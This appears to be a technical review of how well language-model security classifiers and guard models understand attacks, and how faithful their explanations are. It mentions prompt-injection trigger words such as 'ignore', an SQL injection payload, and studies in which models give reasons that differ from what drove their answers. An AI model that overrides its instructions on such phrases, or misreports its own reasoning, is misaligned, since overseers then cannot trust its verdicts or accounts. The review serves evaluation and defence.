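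For the rewriting test, Lu and colleagues chose 100 short programs with known flaws from a standard collection. They marked the lines that caused each flaw and altered only the rest of the code, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. Each new version had to compile and satisfy two human reviewers, who sent five back for revision.

The table gives the models' *reasoning F1*, a score out of 100 that counts a flaw as found only if the model also names its root cause. False alarms on safe code lower the score.

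| Model | Code only: original | Code only: rewritten | Weakness type given: original | Weakness type given: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |

The average fell by 26.7 points, half the original score, when the model was given only the code, and by 14.5 points when it was also given the weakness type. Claude Sonnet 4 improved in the second condition. Its answers explicitly identified the inserted changes, which Lu and colleagues take as a possible sign of training against such edits.

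The researchers also removed comments and function names that gave away the answer, such as the comment "FLAW". If the original programs still contained those hints, removing them explains part of the fall in F1, although a model that needs such a comment is also relying on wording. The fall in F1 also doesn't show whether a model changed its verdict or kept it and named a different cause. To find out whether wording drives the verdict, an experimenter would compare the label's log-odds before and after each rewrite.

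### Results on newer models

More recent models are still sensitive to wording, although the most direct evidence concerns finding flaws rather than explaining them. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Each model worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps to try to produce an input that would crash a program through a known flaw. The researchers then reorganised the code as programmers do during routine maintenance.

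The researchers rebuilt each altered program and ran its own tests. They also spent 48 hours generating inputs for the original, compared the two versions' outputs and confirmed that the original crash still occurred. The agents' average success rate fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. Simpler edits from earlier studies, such as removing comments and renaming variables, lowered it to 26.9%. With four times the usual budget, GPT-5.6 Sol still did 19.8 percentage points worse on the altered code.

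The choice of tasks may exaggerate the effect. Zhu and colleagues included only flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original code. Some of that code was probably written in a way that happened to suit the model, so almost any edit would be likely to make the flaws harder to find. They also found that the direction of an edit mattered less than its type, so that undoing a common reorganisation could hurt detection much as making it did, which fits the same explanation. Choosing tasks without regard to any model's success would give a fairer estimate.

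A model that is accurate on the original wording can still lose accuracy when the input is altered. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict what short programs would output. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time on the standard version, but its accuracy fell by 20% to 24% on altered inputs. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family were right only 38% to 67% of the time, but their accuracy changed little.

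There is also evidence of progress in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). GPT-4 did poorly on vulnerable code that earlier researchers had rewritten to escape detection, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 did much better. This compares models with one another, so it does not measure how much the rewriting still lowers the newer models' performance.

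### Vulnerable functions and their repaired versions

A repaired function keeps nearly all the wording of the vulnerable one but lacks its flaw, so comparing a model's answers on the two can test whether it responds to the flaw or just to the keywords. When Lu and colleagues tested models on real vulnerabilities, no model reached 30% on a measure that required correct reasoning about both versions.

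Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, studied how training contributes to this. They fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, about the size of Gachara's or somewhat larger. All the training sets drew on the same 24,747 vulnerable functions, but the safe examples were either the repaired versions of those functions or unrelated functions from the same projects. They trained each model once on labels alone and once on labels with step-by-step reasoning by GPT-5.4.

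The next table shows how often the models trained with unrelated safe functions raised false alarms.

| Safe functions in the test | Trained on labels only | Trained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | 22% to 30% | 21% to 30% |
| Repaired functions | 94% to 95% | 40% to 65% |

The models trained on labels had learned to separate vulnerable functions from unrelated code, but they flagged almost every repaired function. Their F1 scores on the repaired functions were about 72 to 73 out of 100, roughly what a rule that calls every function vulnerable would score. Huang and colleagues call this failure the "Semantic Trap".

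Some of the effect may come from memory of particular functions. The label-only models found 80% to 85% of the vulnerable functions in the test with unrelated code, but about 97% in the test with repaired code, although both tests drew on the same pool. This may be because many vulnerable functions in the second test had appeared in the models' training data. The models would then have recognised the repaired versions as near copies. They would still be relying on wording, but more narrowly than if they had learned a general rule about what vulnerable code looks like.

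Training on the repaired functions lowered the label-only models' false alarm rate on such functions to between 46% and 68%, but their overall accuracy was only 56% to 58%, about what they would get by calling every function vulnerable. Inaccurate labels may be part of the reason, since Huang and colleagues had evidence only that more than half the labels in each source collection were accurate.

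Huang and colleagues also tried seven edits that preserve the code's behaviour, such as renaming functions and adding comments. F1 fell by 3.86 to 7.21 points for models trained on labels and mostly by no more than 1.12 points for models trained with reasoning. The reasoning-trained models' scores had less room to fall, because these models missed many more vulnerabilities to begin with. Huang and colleagues therefore say that reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

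Gachara's classifier could have the same weakness. Half of its training requests were benign production traffic, most of which probably looked nothing like an attack. Such data does little to teach a model to distinguish an injection from a harmless request that contains the same characters.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

Chatbot developers have measured a similar problem in *guard models*, classifiers that screen messages for abuse. One form of abuse is *prompt injection*, text that tries to override a model's instructions, often by telling the model to "ignore" them. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that detectors had learned to classify prompts as malicious based on words like "ignore", and introduced NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain such words.

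*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how several guard models handled those prompts. Granite raised false alarms on 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word (2 of 113) and 10.62% of prompts with three (12 of 113). Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%, while ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. The increases suggest that trigger words add up as evidence for some models, but the groups contain different prompts, which could differ in more than the number of trigger words. ShieldGemma's result also needs a corresponding test on real attacks, because a guard that rarely flags anything would do equally well.

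### Web attack payloads

Sun and colleagues tested four models from 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on the kind of input that Gachara's classifier receives. Each model read 240 payloads: 100 attacks from public collections, a disguised version of each, and 40 harmless requests. For each payload, the model had to name the type of attack, explain its purpose, identify any disguise and rate its severity.

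| Task | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Right type | 93.1% to 94.8% |
| Explanation of purpose, scored from 0 to 5 | 4.57 to 4.75 |
| Disguised attacks recognised as disguised | 98.9% |
| Plain attacks wrongly called disguised | 59% to 64% |
| Severity rating matches the experts' | 35.4% to 54.6% |

The models identified the type more often for disguised payloads (96.7% to 97.8%) than for undisguised ones (90.7% to 92.9%). Sun and colleagues' reviewers thought the disguises made the attack types easier to tell apart. But the comparison is uneven because the undisguised group included all 40 harmless requests, some of which the models tended to mistake for attacks.

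Explanations are easier to compare, since each disguised attack has its own original. Average explanation scores fell slightly for GLM 5.2 (4.65 to 4.55) and Kimi K3 (4.78 to 4.56) and did not change significantly for the other two models. These results are much better than those on rewritten code. However, the comparison used all 100 pairs, including the 20 whose disguised version was not confirmed as equivalent. The scorer was also DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models under test. Human experts gave similar scores on average but agreed only moderately with DeepSeek about which explanations were better.

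The models recognized disguised attacks almost perfectly, but they also labeled most plain attacks as disguised, so their high recognition rate is weak evidence that they can distinguish the two. On a paired test, a model that labels attacks "disguised" by default would get the disguised version right and the plain version wrong.

In a second experiment, the models judged whether requests were exploitable attacks. They caught 94.9% to 98.3% of 117 working attacks, but they also flagged 28% to 40% of 75 harmless requests. Eight of the attacks went undetected by at least one model. When Sun and colleagues gave the models those eight in the explanation task, all four models correctly described four of them. Evidently, a model that can explain a payload doesn't necessarily use that understanding in its verdict. Eight cases are too few to say how often this happens, and the models answered different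 questions in the two tasks.

### When a keyword is good evidence

The same experiment gives some support for string matching. The OWASP Core Rule Set, which mostly matches patterns, caught 113 of 117 attacks (96.6%) and flagged 20% of the harmless requests, a smaller share than any of the language models did. String matching can work because attack strings are rare in ordinary traffic. If 99 of every 100 requests to a shop that contain `' OR '1'='1` are attacks, a model that flags all of them will make few mistakes.

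This reply is fair, so depending on a keyword is a fault only where the context should override the keyword. On a programming forum, half the requests with that string might be questions about SQL, and the same rule would then produce as many false alarms as correct ones. In Sun and colleagues' test, the Core Rule Set also responded to 45 of 57 requests that looked like attacks but could not work. An operator who wants to know about every attempt may welcome those alerts, but one who wants to know only about successful intrusions will not.

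Function length is another cue that is generally informative but can mislead in particular cases. In the data that Bian and colleagues used, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions had a vulnerability, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. But 81.1% of repairs made the function longer. When a repair lengthened a function by more than 15%, CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher score only 25.8% of the time, much worse than guessing.

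Sometimes a model gives too little weight to a useful keyword. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to detect spam and phishing, which is email that tricks people into giving away money or passwords. They trained one version of each model only on Enron's corporate email and another on a mixture of three collections.

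| Training and test data | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron only | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Three collections combined | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

These F1 scores come from different test sets, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of more varied training. SHAP provides more useful evidence by estimating how much each word contributed to the best Gemma model's verdicts. The model had learned to treat a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy. In one newsletter, phrases such as "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR", and the model let the message through. In emails without that style, "MONEY" and "Opportunity" contributed to correct spam verdicts.

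A security newsletter may really be legitimate, and the labels are unreliable. An audit with the same Gemma model flagged 17% of the Enron emails and 22% of the modern phishing collection as possibly mislabelled. Bobe and colleagues also examined existing emails, which differ in many ways besides style. A controlled test would compare formal and informal versions of one scam, with the same request for money, and do the same for a genuine invoice. If the formal scam scored lower than the informal one, the model would be giving style too much weight.

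An explanation can be faithful even if the model relied on a keyword, depending on what the explanation claims. "The request contains a string common in SQL injection" is a faithful reason if the model matched that string. But "The quotation mark closes the SQL string and adds a condition that is always true" attributes the verdict to the payload's effect. If the score stays high when the same characters do nothing, and drops sharply when another payload has the same effect, that explanation describes the attack correctly but misstates why the model flagged it.

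## Comparing the written explanation with the measured effects

Changing signals and rewording payloads can show what drives a model's verdicts. To learn whether the model's explanations report those drivers, an experimenter must also compare the signals cited in the explanations with the signals' measured effects on the verdicts, over many alerts.

### Citing an inert signal and omitting an active one

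For every signal in an alert, the experimenter records whether the explanation cites it and whether changing it moves the log-odds by more than a threshold chosen in advance.

| | Signal affects the score | Signal has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Correct citation | Inert signal cited |
| Not cited | Active signal omitted | Correct omission |

An analyst who reads about an inert sqlmap header will expect the model to be stricter with sqlmap traffic than it is. If the explanation omits an active admin page, the analyst won't know why routine maintenance keeps setting off alarms. Each error has its own rate:

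omission rate = active signals not cited / all active signals

false citation rate = inert signals cited / all inert signals

Suppose an experimenter takes 200 alerts whose user-agent names sqlmap and swaps in a browser's name. The header is active in 40 alerts and inert in 160. The explanations cite it in 38 of the 40 active cases, an omission rate of 5%, and in 144 of the 160 inert cases, a false citation rate of 90%. Despite the low omission rate, a reader learns almost nothing from seeing the header cited, because it was active in 21% of the alerts where it was cited and in 20% of all the alerts.

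In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) use the same idea. They treat each mention as a prediction that a change to the input mattered, and score the predictions as they would any classifier's.

Somebody has to read at least a sample of the explanations to decide what counts as a citation. A keyword search would count "the user-agent looks normal" as a citation of the user-agent, although the sentence gives no reason for a malicious verdict. The effect must also be measured on the same alert that the model is explaining, because a header can affect the verdict on one alert and have no effect on another.

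### The insertion test

Most signals in an ordinary input have little effect, so those with a larger effect can be hard to find. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) creates them by inserting words into an input until the model's answer changes, then checks whether the new explanation mentions those words. In one example, a model judged how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a musician in a black suit, and answered "neutral". With "blue" inserted before "suit", the model sensibly answered "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention "blue".

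An auditor could start from a harmless request that appears to come from a browser and put `sqlmap/1.0` in the header. If the verdict changes to malicious, the new explanation should mention the header.

Atanasova and colleagues tested four systems built on T5-base, a small, older language model. They inserted words from a trained editing program as well as random adjectives and adverbs. In 31% to 59% of test cases, depending on the system and the task, at least one insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. They tried up to 32 insertions per case and counted a case if even one had this effect, so these percentages are not the share of explanations that are unfaithful. They note that a wider search could find more such cases.

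An inserted word could also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. An explanation that names that part might then be right, but the test would wrongly fail it. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it to be rare. For security alerts, a bigger limitation is that the test gives a result only when the label changes. If a sqlmap header is added to an injection that the model already flags, the label stays the same and the test gives no result.

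The test also detects only omissions. A model that copies the whole request into every explanation always mentions the inserted word, so it always passes.

### Correlating mentions with effects

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out this loophole and proposed a correlation to close it. An explanation should mention influential insertions more often than unimportant ones. For each insertion, they record its effect on the model's label probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. The correlation is

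*r* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)) × (mean effect when mentioned − mean effect when not mentioned) / *s*

where *q* is the share of insertions that the explanations mention and *s* is the standard deviation of the effects. A model that mentions a fixed share of insertions at random will score about zero. If it mentions everything, there is no unmentioned group to compare with and the correlation is undefined.

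The correlation test measures the effect as half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. With two labels, this equals the absolute change in the probability of "malicious". The insertion test counts a rise in that probability from 49% to 51% but not one from 1% to 49%, because only the first changes the label. The correlation test gives the larger rise more weight. Log-odds would be a better measure for alerts that the model is already nearly certain about.

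The correlation can lead to the opposite conclusion from the insertion test. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, when it answered before explaining.

| Task | Influential insertions not mentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions with five options | 24% | 0.08 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29% | 0.41 |

The explanations for the common-sense questions repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer. This lowered the omission rate but made the mentions uninformative.

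Using changed labels instead of probabilities gives a simpler correlation, which suits services that return only text. In the 2025 study, which covered 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that it accounted for 92% of the variation in the original. The insertion test accounted for only 9%. But they also found a weakness that both correlations share, which is that the score depends on how common influential changes are. If *t* is the share of active signals cited, *f* the false citation rate and *k* the number of active signals divided by the number of inert ones, the label-based correlation is

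√*k* × (*t* − *f*) / √((*tk* + *f*) × ((1 − *t*)*k* + 1 − *f*))

If the explanations cite 80% of active signals and 10% of inert ones, the correlation is 0.70 when the two kinds are equally common, but 0.22 when there are 100 inert signals for every active one. In one of the tasks, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger relative of the model on Gachara's card. With so few effective insertions, short explanations scored better than thorough ones, largely because they mentioned fewer inert words.

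An auditor can avoid this by reporting the two error rates separately. Siegel and colleagues also combine the rates from explanations of five lengths into one score that doesn't depend on the balance. Within each model family, larger models did better on this score. But the study's tasks involved everyday common sense, where the reason that sounds right is usually the real one. The researchers warn that faithfulness could be worse when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

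### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compare the input that influences the answer with the input that influences the explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, takes four steps:

1. It estimates how much each input token contributes to the probability of the answer. The estimate is a Shapley value, which comes from hiding random sets of tokens.
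2. It divides each contribution by the sum of their absolute sizes, so that the results lie between −1 and 1.
3. It repeats both calculations for every token of the explanation and averages the results for each input token.
4. It compares the two lists of contributions by their cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that the answer and the explanation depend on the input in the same proportions, and a score near 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated.

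Suppose the payload, header and URL contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to a verdict, but 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to its explanation. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is 0.72, which seems fairly high even though the header contributes five times as much to the explanation as to the verdict.

CC-SHAP doesn't assess what the explanation claims. A sentence that calls the sqlmap header irrelevant could depend on the header as much as a sentence that calls it decisive. Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, like the insertion test and similar methods, measures self-consistency, not faithfulness. In their view, a faithful model must be self-consistent, but a self-consistent model may still use different internal processes to produce its answers and explanations.

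In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) applied an adapted version to 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Phishing emails caught | Legitimate emails passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% | 100% |
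| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 80% | 95% |

The Llama models had almost perfect scores but missed most of the phishing. A model can reach a wrong verdict and still score well if its explanation draws on the same words as the verdict. One phishing email posed as a survey from Chase Bank. Llama 2 called it legitimate, partly because the sender's name matched the bank's, and scored 0.99. WizardLM-2 correctly called it phishing but scored 0.29.

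Kuikel and colleagues describe a trade-off between consistency and accuracy, but three models are too few to establish one. The high scores are also puzzling, because Llama 2 7B scored between −0.11 and −0.04 on three tasks in Parcalabescu and Frank's own experiments, and none of their 11 models scored above 0.25 on those tasks for explanations written after the answer. The difference could come from the emails or from the changes to the calculation, so Llama 2's score of 0.97 is weak evidence that it explains its phishing verdicts well.

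### Predicting the model's other answers

Another approach tests whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's verdicts, regardless of how the explanation was produced. If the explanation gives the injection as the reason for flagging a request, an observer who reads it should be better able to predict the verdict on the same request without the injection. *Simulatability gain* is the improvement in an observer's predictions after reading the explanation.

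Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this to argue that explanations are more faithful than many researchers think. A model answers a question and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, sees the question and the answer and predicts what the first model will say about a similar case. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

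normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using five observers and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs were real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd text that inserting random words can produce. Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

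Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whether or not it reflects the model's own process. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced some explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, which is evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. However, the substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from a reasonable account of the problem, which any competent model could write. A security model that can analyse SQL could write a helpful explanation of another classifier's verdict without any information about how that classifier works.

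An average gain can also hide misleading explanations. Suppose an observer predicts 80 of 100 verdicts correctly without explanations. With them, it corrects 14 mistakes but makes 8 new ones, leaving 86 right. The normalised gain is 30%, but an analyst reading one explanation can't tell whether it helps, misleads or makes no difference. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, explanations misled all five observers in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but the model chose to swerve when the men and women changed places. Mayne and colleagues accept that their average may not be enough for safety-critical uses.

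In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as language models. They used yes-or-no questions that require some factual reasoning, and produced follow-up questions in seven ways, such as replacing a key term or adding a relevant fact. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Reading them raised a weaker language-model observer's accuracy by about 0.31 and a stronger one's by about 0.15.

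The 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, gained far less. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, a normalised gain of about 5%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the added confidence may come from considering the same question a second time, but explanations that raise confidence much more than accuracy are a poor safeguard in a security operations centre. Hong and Roth also found explanations that were persuasive but irrelevant to the follow-up question. One participant correctly predicted the model's answer, then changed the prediction because of a remark about dangerous jobs that didn't determine that answer.

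*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post by researchers at Anthropic, points out that people asked to predict a model's response to a changed input can get the right answer by running that input, if they have access to the model. An analyst who doubts the sentence about sqlmap can likewise replace the header and read the new score. Explanations are more useful for predicting the classifier's behaviour on requests that nobody has thought to run.

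### Asking the model what would change its verdict

A model can also explain its verdict by proposing an edit meant to reverse it, as GPT-4o had to do in the Modbus study. If the verdict stays the same after the edit, the model was wrong about its own behaviour.

In Kalyvas and colleagues' study of film reviews and sentence pairs, small models were often wrong. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-3B, the model Gachara trained further, reversed its verdict on only 22% to 29% of film reviews, depending on the prompt, and on 55% to 72% of sentence pairs. The 72-billion-parameter version reversed its verdict on 83% to 94% of reviews and 92% to 95% of pairs. Gachara's training on one fixed answer format could make the classifier worse at following the kind of request used in that study, or unable to follow it at all.

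Asking models to identify the key evidence first made their edits look more human but had little effect on how often the edits worked. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the edits worked 63% of the time, compared with 62% for a plain request and 65% when the model could see its original verdict in the conversation. The drop in success that Kalyvas and colleagues describe therefore appears only in comparison with the condition where the model could see its verdict.

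If replacing both the injection and the sqlmap header changes the verdict, the header may still have contributed nothing. Removing them together has the same weakness.

### Where the measures disagree

These measures produce conflicting results even on broad questions, such as whether larger models' explanations are more faithful. Siegel and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues found that they are. Mayne and colleagues found a steady improvement with size in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among commercial models, and Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend at all. Differences in tasks and models may explain some of the conflict. But when Parcalabescu and Frank ran several existing tests on Llama 2 7B using the same task, its pass rate ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test.

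*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) compared two other measures and found that they gave conflicting labels to about half of all explanations. Some of that disagreement comes from the cutoff used for one of the measures. An explanation counted as faithful on that measure only if it scored in the top quarter for its dataset, so if the other measure passed 75% of explanations, the two would disagree on at least half.

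The claim on Gachara's card that the user-agent further confirms malicious intent shows how the measures can diverge. Suppose two classifiers both write the explanation on the card. The first uses only the payload to reach its verdict. For the second, the injection alone is enough for a malicious verdict, but the user-agent header also adds 5 to the log-odds of a malicious verdict on any request, which can change the verdict on a harmless request to malicious.

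| Measure | Header has no effect | Header adds to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Citation errors | Counts the header as an inert signal cited | Counts it as a correct citation |
| Mention-effect correlation | Lower, but still positive if the payload is active and cited | Higher |
| Insertion test | No result, since adding the header changes no labels | Passes if the new explanation names sqlmap |
| CC-SHAP | Probably lower, without showing which signal is responsible | Probably higher |
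| Simulatability gain | May mislead observers about harmless sqlmap requests | May help observers with such requests |
| Model's own edit, replacing only the header | Fails | Also fails, because the injection is still enough |

The model's own edit is the most misleading of these for testing the card's claim. "Further confirming" means that the header added evidence, not that the verdict depended on it, so replacing the header can leave the verdict unchanged even when the claim is true.

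Looking for citation errors is the most direct check because it uses the header's measured effect on the request itself, but the result depends on the threshold. If the header adds 0.3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35, an experimenter would accept the sentence about sqlmap at a threshold of 0.2 but reject it at 0.5.

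## When the reasoning is written before the verdict

Gachara's classifier explains its label only after writing it, but many newer models write their reasoning first, so the reasoning can affect the label. The alert is still in the model's input, so it can also affect the label directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. A model that recognises an injection immediately could take the shortcut and write several sentences of reasoning before giving a label it would have given anyway.

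Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a model's step-by-step reasoning can omit a factor that biased its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) then tested whether stated reasoning is ever faithful by editing it to see if the answer changed. The two tests can give different results for the same text, because reasoning may leave out one influence and still be necessary for the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this possibility by replacing all of the reasoning with three dots.

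### Cutting, altering and swapping the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences, and they edited it in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and had the model write the rest again.
- They reworded the beginning and had the model continue, in case the answer depended on the exact phrasing.
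- They replaced it with rows of dots, in case the model merely benefited from having more text to process.

Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and the dots didn't improve it, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. An alert with a famous injection string is probably more like the science questions, because a model can label it without working anything out.

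The same kinds of edit can test reasoning about the request on Gachara's card.

| Edit | Example | What a changed verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Stop after the sentence about the query | The later sentences affected the label |
| Alter a fact | Write that the user-agent names Firefox, not sqlmap | The label depends on what the reasoning says about the header |
| Swap | Insert the reasoning from a harmless request | The reasoning can outweigh the request itself |
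| Remove | Replace all the reasoning with dots | The model needed the reasoning |

Reasoning usually ends with a conclusion, which can spoil the second test. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, found that when two Qwen3 models were given only the last line of the reasoning, their accuracy stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy with all of it. If the experimenter changes "sqlmap" to "Firefox" but leaves "so the request is malicious" in place, the label will probably stay the same whatever role the header played. The experimenter can avoid this by cutting the text after the altered sentence and letting the model continue from there. The experimenter should also alter the sentences about the query and the header together, since either one alone may be enough to produce the verdict.

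Cutting reasoning off by accident can also distort results. A first experiment in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) seemed to show that reasoning helped a model avoid a mistake. But of the 35 reasoning runs without a clear answer, 31 had hit the 1,024-token limit before the reasoning was finished. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit disappeared. A model might also detect edits to its reasoning and behave differently. This is probably a smaller problem, because Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent models detect such changes with very modest accuracy.

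### How far current models depend on their reasoning

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three open models after every sentence and measured each model's confidence in its answer at that point. Confidence typically jumped at one sentence and then stayed high. Depending on the task, the jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Much of the text after the jump consisted of apparent doubts and rechecks that left the answer unchanged. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also found that answers often settle early.

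Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics. When they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. Cutting the text after the jump made no difference, but altering half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. A sentence that contributed nothing to a verdict might therefore still overturn it if the sentence were wrong.

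These results leave out the easiest cases, because Scalena and colleagues dropped problems that the model solved without reasoning. Obvious attacks would often be among those cases, and the entire reasoning may make no difference to their verdicts.

Li and colleagues ran a swap test. They edited source passages to change the answer to a question, for example by changing the comedian Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. A model reasoned from one version of a passage and then had to answer when shown the other version. In one condition, it continued directly from its old reasoning. In the other, it received the old reasoning and the current passage in a new request. The table shows the results for one of two question sets.

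| Model | Accuracy gained from reasoning, continued | Accuracy gained from reasoning, new request | Followed current evidence, continued | Followed current evidence, new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 points | 8.3 points | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 points | 3.7 points | 14.1% | 60.1% |

Removing the reasoning would suggest that gpt-oss-20b relied on it equally in both conditions, but the swap shows that the model behaved very differently in the two conditions when the reasoning and the evidence conflicted. For two of the three models, most of the difference came from the order of the inputs, since the current passage came last in the new request. Telling a model to verify its old reasoning did not solve the problem, but having it reason again usually did. If a notice about an authorised sqlmap test arrives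 after a model has analysed an alert, the operator should ask for a fresh analysis.

Other edits also have large effects. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted instructions into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, such as one to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The share of lists with the expected name fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, and the models often gave unrelated reasons when asked about the omission. However, an explicit instruction is much stronger than a remark about a header. In *World Models in Words* (2026), editing one physical fact, such as the direction of a force, changed 84.1% of closed models' answers on average, but the test asked the models directly whether the edit changed their answer.

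A model can also give correct answers with invalid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school mathematics problems after swapping each problem's reasoning with that of an unrelated problem. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in training, without ever producing valid reasoning. They may have done useful computation internally, but their written steps did not describe a solution.

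### Comparing internal concepts with and without reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's internal activity when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that translates this activity into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They treated each feature as a concept, found the concepts active at the answer in both runs, and removed these from the direct run. Their measure is

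Δp = probability of the answer − probability of the answer without the shared concepts

A large drop means the direct answer depended on concepts that were also active after the reasoning. As a control, Wang and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one run. Removing these had almost no effect, so the drop does not come merely from disturbing the model. The pattern held in five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters.

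Overlap poorly predicted the size of the drop. When the concepts in the two runs overlapped more than the median, the drop was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some concepts with strong effects never appeared in the written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as evidence of faithful reasoning, but it doesn't show that the written sentences produced the answer. They examined only cases where the direct and reasoned answers agreed. If a model's answer was fixed before it wrote any reasoning, many of the same concepts would probably be active with and without the reasoning. With a security alert, a concept for SQL injection could drive both answers even if a sentence about sqlmap had no effect.

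### CrowdStrike's triage classifier

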